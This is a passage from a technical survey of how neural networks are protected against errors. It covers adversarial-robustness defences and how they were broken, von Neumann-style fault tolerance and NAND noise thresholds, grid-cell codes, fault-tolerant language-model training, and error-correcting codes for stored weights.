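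If brightness values are spread evenly, the encoding does not reduce the average change an attacker can make. Suppose the attacker can move each pixel by 0.031. Some of these moves have no effect, such as raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.691. But about 31% of the pixels are close enough to the next step in the attacker's direction to move by a full level, or 0.1, so the average change is still 0.031.

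Buckman and colleagues reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attack had been too weak. The encoding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient attacks fail, and Buckman and colleagues had used a special attack on the encoded bits. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding, but calculated the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. With pixel changes of up to 0.031, the results were:

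| Model | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against the weaker attack. The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak, because it reduced accuracy only to 80%, while images made to fool a different network, which should be a weaker attack, reduced it to 67%.

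Defences that compress an image as a JPEG or reduce its number of brightness levels also act after the attacker has changed it. Athalye and colleagues defeated both by ignoring the processing step when they calculated the gradient. Such processing may still affect what a network learns, so the fact that it comes after the attack does not prove that it is useless. But it cannot recover information about the original image that the altered image has lost.

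### Moving the boundary instead

Fourier stabilisation, which Raviv and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes a trained neuron's weights so that the inputs lie further from the decision boundary on average. It adds no redundancy, so it needs no encoder to act before the attacker. However, the new weights change some answers even when nobody has tampered with the input.

The method assumes inputs of ±1. Let the original neuron be h(x) = sign(w · x − θ), and let v and μ be its new weights and threshold. If v is scaled so that its largest weight has size 1, the ℓ1 distance from an input to the new boundary is |v · x − μ|. Raviv and colleagues choose v to maximise the average, over all 2ⁿ inputs, of

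h(x) · (v · x − μ).

This is the distance to the new boundary, counted as positive where the new neuron agrees with the old one and as negative where it disagrees. Multiplying out and averaging gives

v₁ĥ₁ + v₂ĥ₂ + … + vₙĥₙ − μĥ₀,

where ĥᵢ is the average of xᵢh(x), the Fourier coefficient of that input, and ĥ₀ is the average of h(x). Each new weight appears in one term and must lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice is +1 if ĥᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The sign of ĥᵢ is the same as that of wᵢ, because raising xᵢ from −1 to +1 can only move the answer in the direction of wᵢ. The solution is therefore

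vᵢ = sign(wᵢ).

An engineer can apply it without using training data or calculating Fourier coefficients. On the scale where the largest original weight has size 1, the average distance to the boundary cannot fall if the threshold stays the same.

The neuron with weights (2, 1, 1, 1) and threshold 0 has a weighted sum whose absolute value is 5 for two of the 16 inputs, 3 for six and 1 for eight, an average of 2.25. Dividing by the largest weight gives a mean distance of 1.125. Stabilisation changes the weights to (1, 1, 1, 1). The absolute value of the sum is then 4 for two inputs, 2 for eight and 0 for six, so the mean distance rises to 1.5. Stabilisation also changes the output from −1 to +1 for the three inputs where x₁ and exactly one other input are −1, because their sum rises from −1 to 0.

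The choice of threshold also matters:

| Weights | Threshold | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0 of 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 of 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.875 | 1 | 3 of 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 of 16 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean distance increases but the smallest distance falls to zero, because six inputs lie on the boundary. A threshold of 1 gives larger distances with the same number of changed answers. A threshold of 5 gives an even larger mean distance, but the neuron always outputs −1. This is why Raviv and colleagues fix the threshold before they choose the weights.

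Because the new weights are all ±1, a single parity bit could protect the stabilised neuron against one erasure. The stabilised neuron would need five bits, compared with six for the original. However, the parity bit would preserve the stabilised neuron's answers, including the three that had changed.

### How many answers can change

Raviv and colleagues prove that the share of inputs whose answer changes is at most

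(3/2) · (C/√n + √(C²/n + √(2/π) · γ)),

where C is about 0.47. The term γ is the new neuron's mean distance minus the average that the method maximises, with both divided by √n. It is zero if every changed answer belongs to an input exactly on the new boundary, as in the example with threshold 0.

The bound is loose. In that example it allows 70.5% of the answers to change, but only 18.75% do. With 784 inputs and γ = 0, it allows 5%. If the 784 weights instead follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0, the bound is about 56%, but only about 21% of the answers change. Changing a fifth of every neuron's answers could badly damage a network, so stabilising all the neurons may be a poor choice.

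Raviv and colleagues therefore stabilise only some neurons in the first layer, the only layer whose inputs are guaranteed to be binary. They rank the neurons by how much stabilisation increases their mean distance, then stabilise them in that order as long as accuracy on a separate set of examples stays above a chosen minimum.

### Malware and hate speech

They tested the method on networks with smooth activations and three collections of data:

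- PDFRate describes PDF files, some of them malicious, by 135 features such as file size, author and the number of times certain keywords occur.
- Hidost contains 658,763 PDF files, described by 961 yes-or-no features of their internal structure.
- The hate-speech data consist of 33,776 posts from the social network Gab, described by which of the 200 most common words they contain.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack repeatedly flips the bit with the greatest effect on the output. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an example that the network already misclassifies and moves it as close as possible to the original. The Brendel–Bethge attack can also change a bit's value by a fraction.

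On PDFRate, the Brendel–Bethge attack with a total change of up to 10, equivalent to five flips, reduced the original network's accuracy to almost zero. The stabilised network was about 70% accurate under this attack and 98% accurate on unaltered files. Under the saliency map attack, stabilising the network raised accuracy from 0% to 60%. On Hidost, it raised accuracy from nearly 0% to 60% under both attacks, while accuracy on unaltered files remained at 99%.

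The effect on the hate speech data set was much smaller. The best reported result was a rise from 30% to nearly 70% under the Brendel–Bethge attack, but this was for a total change of only 1, which is half a flip. When the networks used ReLU, stabilisation had no apparent effect on this data set and a smaller effect on the others.

Stabilisation also improved networks that had already undergone adversarial training. On Hidost, after four rounds of that training, stabilisation raised accuracy from about 20% to 80% under a total change of up to 24. This is evidence that the two methods can complement each other, though Raviv and colleagues trained and tested with closely related attacks.

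These results carry no guarantee. The theory covers the average over all possible inputs and assumes each is equally likely, whereas real files have features that are rare or tend to occur together. The gains on malware suggest that the method can work without this assumption. But an attacker who can choose among many malicious files will look for one close to the boundary, and the example with threshold 0 shows that stabilisation can move inputs closer to it.

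Both attacks also predate the defence and depend on gradients. Replacing small trained weights with ±1 can make a neuron's sums much larger. Unless the sums are scaled back, they may fall where a smooth activation is so flat that its gradient almost disappears, as happened with Verma and Swami's output codes. Testing with an attack adapted to the stabilised neurons would show how much of the improvement is real.

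## Reliable computation from unreliable neurons

Most of the codes described so far rely on a part that never fails. The decoder of an output code has to add correctly, and the parity gate in *CodNN* has to multiply correctly. Error correction assumes that only the data can go wrong. Fault tolerance is harder because any part may fail, including the parts that find and repair errors. Extra checking hardware adds faults of its own, so it doesn't obviously help.

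John von Neumann (1952) studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. His components were relays or highly simplified neurons, each either on or off. He regarded their errors as a normal part of how a machine works, as important to its design as its logic.

### Voting with faulty voters

Suppose three copies of a component each output the wrong bit with probability q, independently of one another. A voter takes the majority, but the voter itself outputs the wrong bit with probability p. The result is then wrong with probability

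q′ = p + (1 − 2p)(3q² − 2q³),

where 3q² − 2q³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. A designer can repeat the step by feeding three such results into another voter, and so on. Starting from copies that are wrong 5% of the time, the error develops as follows:

| Voter's failure rate | After one vote | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
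| 20% | 20.4% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 50% |

With the better voter, the error settles just above the voter's own failure rate, but with the worse one it climbs to 50%, which makes the output no better than a coin toss. The threshold between these outcomes is p = 1/6. Von Neumann's cruder argument proved that reliable computation is possible whenever the failure rate is below 0.73%, but did not rule it out at higher rates.

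A single wire carrying a voter's output can be no more reliable than the voter. To reduce the error further, von Neumann represented each bit by a bundle of wires, with the majority giving the bit's value. The supplement to *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recursive version. The designer replaces each gate with a group of gates that works on bundles of three wires and ends in three majority votes, then replaces every gate in that group, including those in the voters, with another such group.

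To see why this helps, suppose a group fails only if at least two of its gates fail, and that this happens with probability 100p². The threshold is then 1%. If p is 0.1%, the failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000 after one round of replacement, 1 in a million after two and 1 in 10 billion after three. If p is 2%, it rises to 4% and then 16%. Below the threshold, each round roughly squares the failure rate but only multiplies the number of gates by a constant. A version of an N-gate circuit with a total error probability of at most ε therefore needs only about N · log^b(N/ε) unreliable gates, for some constant b. According to Gacs's *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, von Neumann's own design replaced N components with a number proportional to N log N.

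The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

### The exact threshold for NAND gates

A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can compute any Boolean function, meaning any function from bits to a single bit. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one place. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found exactly how unreliable NAND gates can be before formulas built from them can no longer compute reliably.

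Their error reducer has three NAND gates and reads four independent copies of a bit. Two gates read two copies each, and the third combines their results. If all three gates work, the output is right unless at least two copies are wrong. Let u be the probability that each copy is 1. After one layer of gates that fail with probability p, the probability of a 1 is

f(u) = (1 − p) − (1 − 2p)u²,

and after the second layer it is f(f(u)). For p = 5%, repeating the procedure moves any u below 61.2% towards 19.6%, and any u above 61.2% towards 91.6%. The first of these values represents 0 and the second represents 1. They are far from perfect, but they stay apart however long the calculation runs.

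The two stable values are

(1 ± √(4(1 − p)(1 − 2p) − 3)) / (2(1 − 2p)).

They move together as p grows and merge when the expression under the root reaches zero, at

p = (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 8.86%.

Above this rate, every starting value leads to the same result, so the wire no longer carries information about the original bit. Below it, an ordinary NAND gate can operate between rounds of error reduction. The hardest case is when one input is 0 and the other is 1. With p = 5%, the gate then gives the correct output, 1, with probability 78.9%, and further error reduction brings this back to 91.6%.

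Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates does better in a formula, and conjectured the same for circuits in general. Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. For an odd number k of inputs, Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, determined the exact threshold for formulas, which gives these values:

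| Inputs per gate | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |

The threshold approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows. Letting the wires carry three symbols instead of two can also raise it. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) shows that gates using three symbols can compute any binary function at noise rates below 1/6. This figure is only roughly comparable with 8.9%, because a gate with three possible outputs can be wrong in two ways.

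All of these figures are for gates that fail independently. The 8.9% figure for NAND gates also requires every gate to fail at exactly the same rate. Evans and Pippenger rely on errors that cancel one another, so more reliable gates can make some results worse. Unger (2010) finds the equal-rate requirement unsatisfactory, since a manufacturer who can make only unreliable gates would have to make them all equally unreliable. Evans and Pippenger also give a rougher argument that works for any mixture of failure rates, but only up to 1.19%.

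Each round of error reduction in a formula also quadruples the size of the part that produces the bit, because each of the four copies of the bit needs its own copy of that part.

### Averaging a continuous value

Neurons in the brain and in most artificial networks produce continuous values. Two kinds of fault can affect them. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, may fail to transmit, so the receiving neuron gets 0. This is the erasure from *CodNN*. Analogue noise may also shift every output slightly by a random amount.

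Zlokapa and colleagues first adapt von Neumann's voting to synaptic failure. They replace the majority with the median, which four ReLU neurons can compute for three positive values. If three copies of a value should all be 0.7 and one synapse fails, the copies become 0.7, 0 and 0.7, and the median is still 0.7. The neurons that compute the median can also fail, but in simulations the recursive scheme worked as long as each neuron's failure probability was below 3.72%.

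Majority voting among three copies does not work for analogue noise, because all three values are slightly wrong and no vote can recover the exact original. Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. If each copy has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of N copies has standard deviation σ/√N, so one more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many copies. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.005 takes 10,000 copies, and reducing it to 0.0005 takes a million. Majority voting on bits reduces errors much faster. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the vote itself adds no errors, a vote among nine copies fails in 0.089% of cases, and a vote among 15 in 0.0034%.

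### The grid code

Rats have grid cells, which fire when the animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal grid. These cells belong to several groups with different grid spacings. The activity of one group shows only where the animal is within a repeating pattern, but the combined activity of the groups can identify its position. In 2011 Sreenivasan and Fiete showed that this arrangement works as an error-correcting code for a continuous quantity.

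In the one-dimensional version, the encoder divides a number x by several whole numbers, called moduli, that have no common factors. It keeps only the fractional part of each result, called a phase. With moduli 3, 4 and 5, the number 7 gives 7/3, 7/4 and 7/5, so the phases are 1/3, 3/4 and 2/5. The decoder compares these phases φⱼ with those of every candidate k by calculating the score

cos 2π(k/3 − φ₁) + cos 2π(k/4 − φ₂) + cos 2π(k/5 − φ₃).

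Each cosine is 1 if the phases match and smaller if they differ, so the right number scores 3. If only the numbers 0 to 11 are permitted, no other candidate scores more than about 0.81. Each number from 0 to 59 has a different combination of three phases, so all 60 could be permitted, but two wrong candidates would then score 2.31, because they match two of the phases exactly and are close on the third.

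The unused numbers are the code's redundancy. Suppose noise shifts the last phase from 0.4 to 0.5:

| Candidate | Score without noise | Score with the shifted phase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 31 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| 43 | 2.31 | 2.81 |

The decoder still chooses 7 by a wide margin if the range is 0 to 11, but it cannot choose between 7 and 43 if the range is 0 to 59. The smaller range also lets the code survive the loss of a whole phase, since any two of the three are enough to identify a number from 0 to 11.

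A practical grid code has many more moduli. The number of distinguishable values grows with the product of the moduli, so a designer can add moduli while keeping the range fixed. The correct candidate's score grows in proportion to the number of moduli M. Wrong candidates' scores typically grow only like √M, because their positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The probability of a decoding error falls exponentially with M. Unlike repetition, the grid code can do this without its information rate shrinking to zero.

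### Calculating with phases

Zlokapa and colleagues built the encoder and decoder out of noisy neurons and made them part of the computation. A code that only protected stored information and relied on a perfect decoder would provide error correction, but not reliable computation from unreliable neurons.

The number 0 stands for false and 7 for true. To combine two bits, the network adds their phases. If both are true, the sums are 2/3, 3/2 and 4/5. Dropping the whole part of 3/2 gives 2/3, 1/2 and 4/5, which are the phases of 14. The decoder therefore only has to choose between 0, 7 and 14, which mean that neither, one or both of the bits are true. It has one neuron for each possibility, with fixed weights that produce the cosine score. A step function switches a neuron on if its score is high enough.

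The encoder then converts the result back into phases and completes the calculation. For the AND of the two bits, it sends the phases of 7 if the neuron for 14 is on, and those of 0 otherwise. For XOR, which is true when exactly one bit is true, it sends the phases of 7 only if the neuron for 7 is on. If the decoder chooses correctly, it removes the noise that has built up, and only the new noise from the encoder remains.

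### The theorem

Zlokapa and colleagues, who published a revised version in 2024 as *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, assume that every neuron's output contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Every synapse also fails with probability p, and no neuron may have more than a fixed number of synapses. Their theorem concerns a Boolean formula with N gates. There are thresholds σ₀ and p₀, both above zero, such that if σ < σ₀ and p < p₀, a network of

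O(N log(N/ε))

faulty neurons can compute the formula with an error probability of at most ε. The O means that the size grows no faster than this expression multiplied by a constant.

For Gaussian noise alone, the number of moduli that each coded neuron needs is approximately

M ≈ e^(aσ²) · (1 + 2σ²) · log(1/ε),

where ε is now the permitted error of that one neuron and a does not depend on the noise. The exponential arises because noisy phases no longer match exactly. The average of cos 2πξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise, is e^(−2π²σ²). A phase with σ = 0.1 therefore contributes 0.82 to the right candidate's score on average instead of 1, and a phase with σ = 0.5 contributes only 0.007. The signal is still proportional to M and the random variation to √M, so enough moduli can overcome any amount of noise. They require a neuron with enough synapses to read them all, however, and it is the limit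 on synapses that creates the threshold.

A grid code cannot reliably correct synaptic failures, so Zlokapa and colleagues build a NAND gate from grid-coded neurons and use it in Evans and Pippenger's construction, which tolerates a gate failure rate of up to 8.9%. Putting one code inside another in this way is called concatenation. If the outer construction were a formula, the number of gates would multiply at every level of depth and grow faster than N log(N/ε). The size in the theorem therefore seems to require shared bundles of wires, as in von Neumann's design.

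### Comparing the thresholds with a brain

Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the brain has only about ten moduli, too few for the grid code alone to cope with realistic noise. However, each grid pattern occurs in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 copies. They therefore simulated a NAND gate with ten moduli and 3,000 copies of every phase:

| | Gaussian noise σ | Synaptic failure rate p |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated by the simulated gate | about 1.4 | about 0.7 |
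| Estimate for biological neurons | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The biological noise estimates lie inside the tolerated region, so such noise would not rule out fault-tolerant computation. Zlokapa and colleagues stress that only experiments could show whether the brain computes this way.

Repetition removes most of the noise in this simulation. Averaging 3,000 copies reduces noise of 1.4 to about 0.026, and the ten-modulus grid code only has to correct what remains. The network also compensates for missing signals by dividing the average by 1 − p, so its designer has to know the failure rate p. If the network is designed for half its synapses to fail and 60% do, the average comes out at 80% of the right value, no matter how many copies are used.

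### Bits don't need a grid code

The theorem is about Boolean formulas, whose signals are always 0 or 1, so rounding can remove small amounts of noise completely. Zlokapa and colleagues' supplement illustrates this with two noisy NAND gates whose signals are −1 and +1. The gate that first rounds its inputs supports reliable computation up to noise of σ ≈ 0.74, compared with about 0.34 for the gate that uses a smooth formula.

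A simple calculation shows what repetition and rounding can do if no synapses fail. Represent each bit by R step neurons that output 0 or 1 plus Gaussian noise. To compute an AND, each neuron in the next group averages the R copies of each input, adds the two averages and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. The total should be at least 0.5 away from this limit, and its noise has standard deviation σ√(2/R). The probability of a wrong answer is therefore less than

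e^(−R/(16σ²)).

For σ = 0.5, about 110 copies of each neuron, each with 220 inputs, keep the total error of a million-gate computation below one in a million. The number of copies grows with σ² · log(N/ε), whereas the number of moduli in the grid code grows exponentially with σ². Plain repetition is therefore better for bits and Gaussian noise, and the theorem does not depend on the grid code's special strengths.

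Those strengths matter for quantities with many possible values, where repetition becomes expensive. Zlokapa and colleagues do extend their formula for M to networks with ReLU activations and normally distributed weights. These networks still use whole-number weights and a finite set S of permitted values, and the constant in the exponent becomes

a = 4π²(1 + |S| · m · α²/3),

where |S| is the number of values, m the number of inputs and α the standard deviation of the weights. With ten values, 100 inputs and α = 1, a is about 13,200. The factor e^(aσ²) is then 3.7 for σ = 0.01, but about 2 × 10¹⁴ for σ = 0.05. Repetition can reduce σ before the grid code acts, at the cost of more neurons.

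The overhead is large even for simple tasks. Zlokapa and colleagues give the example of a circuit that multiplies two two-bit numbers using eight gates. The digit reader performs 234,752 multiplications per image, which would take about 1.9 million gates even if all its numbers had two bits. With ten moduli and 3,000 copies, just representing one gate's output takes 30,000 neurons, so representing the outputs of all these gates would take about 56 billion.

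### Noise that neurons share

The simulated thresholds also require independent noise. If the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ, the average of R copies has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

If the correlation between copies is ρ = 0.01, averaging 3,000 of them reduces the noise only as much as averaging 97 independent copies would, and no number of copies could bring it below σ/10. Biological noise of 0.5 would then fall to about 0.051, twice the 0.026 that the simulated gate tolerates. Even this small correlation could therefore move the brain out of the fault-tolerant region, even without synaptic failures.

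Some theorems limit the errors directly instead of assuming they are independent. *Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) considers networks in which neurons and connections fail within set constraints. It proves when a network with redundant parts will fire, based on the behaviour of a simpler, reliable network. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) studies threshold networks with integer weights, including some that can rebuild their own weights. In these networks, a disturbance smaller than 1/2 cannot change a neuron's output, whether the disturbance is random, correlated or slowly drifting. Replicating every unit multiplies this margin. The paper also gives a threshold for one model of random noise.

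An attacker's errors are neither random nor independent, so Zlokapa and colleagues' theorem does not cover them. Like the parity code, a fault-tolerant network does not protect against changes made to an image before it reaches the network.

### Quantum computers and brains

Quantum computers face a harder version of this problem because their basic units, qubits, are very sensitive to noise, and a machine cannot copy an unknown qubit and usually cannot measure one without disturbing it. Quantum codes therefore spread one logical qubit over several physical ones and check only relations between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives an informal version of the threshold theorem. If the error rate at each location is below a fixed threshold, a noisy machine can run a circuit of size N with high accuracy using O(N log^c N)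 operations, for some constant c. As in von Neumann's recursive scheme, the designer makes a protected version of the circuit and then protects that version in the same way.

In *Quantum error correction and biological error correction*, Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues (2026) compare quantum error correction with error correction in the brain. They liken physical qubits to small groups of neurons, logical qubits to quantities such as an animal's position, and failed checks to signals of inconsistent activity. They do not suggest that the brain uses quantum effects.

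In their mathematical model, three units each flip at rate γ, and recovery towards the majority happens at rate κ. They add the probability that the first two units disagree to the probability that the last two do. In the long run, this sum is

4γ / (κ + 4γ)

for both the qubits and the groups of neurons. The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because both models describe independent flips and a majority vote among three units. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that any set of two-state elements with the same coupling would give this result. They did not estimate either rate from recordings, and they call independent noise an approximation, since groups of neurons that receive the same input may flip together.

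The model does not demonstrate fault tolerance, because its recovery step is error-free and always moves the system towards the right majority. Even perfect recovery cannot correct the error when two or more of the three qubits flip in the same cycle. In one quantum simulation, each qubit flips with probability 2% per cycle, so this happens in 0.12% of cycles. Over the 60 simulated cycles, the chance of at least one uncorrectable error is about 7%.

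### Language models trained with faults

Ila Fiete and Isaac Chuang, who worked on the 2022 theorem, have since tested whether networks can learn fault tolerance. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) describes the earlier construction as "not necessarily" efficient. The three researchers trained thousands of language models, with 8 million to 930 million weights, on simulated faulty chips. The faults removed random blocks of four products from the sums inside each layer, with a probability of up to 20% per block.

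They measured the cost by finding the size η of an ordinary model, trained and run without faults, that performs as well as a faulty model with N weights. The ratio η/N resembles the rate of a code, since it is the share of the model that does useful work. If the models had learned only a form of repetition, this share should have kept falling as they grew. Instead it fell at first and rose again beyond a certain size. McCourt and colleagues fitted this with

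ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n² − A,

where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to a fixed reference, the constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the fault rate, and A describes what happens in much larger models. They conjecture that η/N stays above some positive constant at any size, provided the fault rate is below a threshold.

The fitted curve cannot settle this because the experiments were too small to measure A. Without A, the curve would keep rising until a faulty model outperformed a fault-free model of the same size, so something has to stop the rise. If faults permanently raise the lowest error a model can reach, η/N will eventually fall to zero. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a test with about 100 billion weights would take around 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used.

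Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when faults appeared later, and at high enough fault rates, more training data made them worse. Models trained with faults needed more training data, but they lost almost no further capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one in training.

The simulation also introduced no faults in the activation functions, the first and last layers, or several smaller operations, although these account for less than 1% of the arithmetic in large models. It replaced every faulty block with zeros, which assumes that the chip detects all its errors. Undetected errors could be of any size, and the simulation included none.

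## Protecting stored weights against bit flips

In the language-model simulations of McCourt and colleagues, a faulty chip replaced every lost product with zero. A memory fault instead changes a stored weight to some other number, and the damage depends mostly on which bit flipped.

### Where the flip lands

Engineers often store trained weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. In the usual format, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the weight 19 is 00010011. Flipping the last bit gives 18, which hardly matters. Flipping the second bit gives 83, and flipping the first gives −109. A single flip moves the weight by at most 128 steps, about half the range.

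The 32-bit floating-point format allows far larger jumps. It has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies the rest. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight of about 0.0107, which is 1.375 × 2⁻⁷. Its exponent bits are 01111000. Single flips change it as follows:

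| Flipped bit | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.0107 |
| First exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 3.7 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 5.8 × 10⁻²² |
| Last exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0215 |
| First fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0146 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0107 (a change of less than a billionth) |

Of the first two exponent bits, only the first is dangerous to flip. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight, while flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor and at worst removes one connection. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network, so flipping it almost always multiplies the weight.

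*Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) shows that even in the shorter 16-bit floating-point format, one bit flip can turn 0.33 into 21,840. Integers are safer because their range is limited. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with 8-bit weights withstood memory faults better than higher-precision versions, including 32-bit floating point. Converting a network to 8-bit integers therefore gives some protection even without an error-correcting code.

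### The standard memory code

Error-correcting memory usually adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Seven of them work like the three check bits in Hamming's small code, so the pattern of failed checks gives the position of a single flip. The eighth is a parity bit for the whole word. One flip makes the overall parity wrong, and the memory corrects the bit that the other checks identify. Two flips leave the overall parity right but make some of the seven checks fail, so the memory reports an uncorrectable error. The code is called SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection.

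*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) presents SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection) as a foundation for protecting network weights. SECDED needs an overall parity bit to distinguish single errors from double errors. The paper's explanation instead treats two failed parity checks as the sign of a double error, but a single flipped data bit also makes at least two Hamming checks fail.

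Longer words need less extra storage for check bits but give weaker protection. Protecting each 8-bit weight separately would take five check bits, adding 62.5% to storage. A word of 128 data bits needs only nine, or 7%, but the code can then correct only one flip per 128 data bits instead of one per 64.

The code fails when two or more bits flip in the same word. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights. Stored as 8-bit integers, they fill 1.46 million words. If each bit flips independently with probability 1 in 10,000, about 37 of these words contain two or more flips. At 1 in 1,000, about 3,600 do.

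### Setting suspect weights to zero

A network can often do without a few of its weights, so it may be enough to detect a damaged weight and discard it. Qin and colleagues use 15 bits of each 16-bit weight for its value and the last as a parity bit. If the parity is wrong, the program sets the weight to zero, which they call weight nulling. This works because most trained weights are close to zero, so zeroing one usually changes it little, whereas a flip in the leading bit of their format changes a weight by half the range between the smallest and largest weights.

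The method takes one bit in 16 from the weight's precision and needs no additional memory. Qin and colleagues measured the highest bit error rate at which a network kept 95% of its original accuracy:

| Task | Without nulling | With nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Telling cats from dogs | 0.0001% | 0.025% |
| Film reviews, errors in the recurrent layer | 1.2% | 1.5% |
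| Film reviews, errors in the word-embedding layer | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The networks that were most fragile to begin with gained the most. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of the 16-bit weights contain a flip, so the CIFAR-10 network in effect lost one connection in 60. The parity check misses two flips in the same weight, but at this rate only about one weight in 8,000 has two.

Qin and colleagues also tried to make flips less harmful by changing which bit string stands for which number. They sort the strings by their number of ones, so that a flip moves a string only to a neighbouring group. The largest change a flip can cause, as a share of the range, shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, but slowly. With 16 bits, by their argument, it is at most 37% of the range, compared with 50% for ordinary binary numbers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly.

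### Check bits inside the weights

Guan and colleagues keep the standard code but store its check bits inside the weights. In nine well-known image classifiers with 8-bit weights, between 95% and 99.8% of the weights had an absolute value below 32, and more than 99% were below 64. If a weight lies between −64 and 63, its second bit is a copy of its sign bit, so that position can hold a check bit instead.

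Eight such weights form a 64-bit word. If seven of them are small, they free seven bits and leave 57 bits of data. A SECDED code for 57 data bits needs seven check bits, which fit in the freed positions. When the memory reads the word, it corrects any single flip and then restores each borrowed position by copying the sign bit. This takes some extra wiring but, according to Guan and colleagues, no extra time.

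Large weights can occur anywhere, and recording their positions would use up the space saved. Guan and colleagues therefore retrain the network so that only the last weight in each group of eight can be large. After every training step, they set any of the first seven weights above 63 to 63 and any below −64 to −64. For SqueezeNet, a small network for mobile devices, the first such adjustment cut accuracy from 57.0% to 11.5%. After about four passes through the training images, accuracy had recovered to 57.1%.

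They then flipped random bits in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the loss of accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten trials:

| Protection | Extra memory | ResNet-18, 1 flip in 10,000 bits | ResNet-18, 1 in 1,000 | SqueezeNet, 1 in 10,000 | SqueezeNet, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.4 | 73.0 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| Parity bit, suspect weights set to zero | 12.5% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
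| Standard SECDED | 12.5% | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Check bits inside the weights | 0% | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

The losses are probably relative to the original accuracy, since ResNet-18's was only 69.1%. The in-place code performs like the standard one because it corrects the same errors. Both do better than zeroing for the same number of check bits, but zeroing prevents most of the loss. At one flip in a million bits, even the unprotected networks lost at most 0.3%.

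Retraining needs the training data and computing time. *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* describes a code that reduces the storage for parity bits without retraining. It reports that this code tolerates, without loss of accuracy, bit error rates 15.1 times as high on average as the in-place code does, and 122.5 times as high as weight nulling does.

*NN-ECC* (Ahmed, Hemaram and Tahoori, 2024) embeds the code in the weights through multi-task learning, training the network both to classify well and to have weights that carry their own check bits. This requires some approximation, because a parity bit switches whenever any bit it covers changes, and ordinary training needs quantities that vary smoothly.

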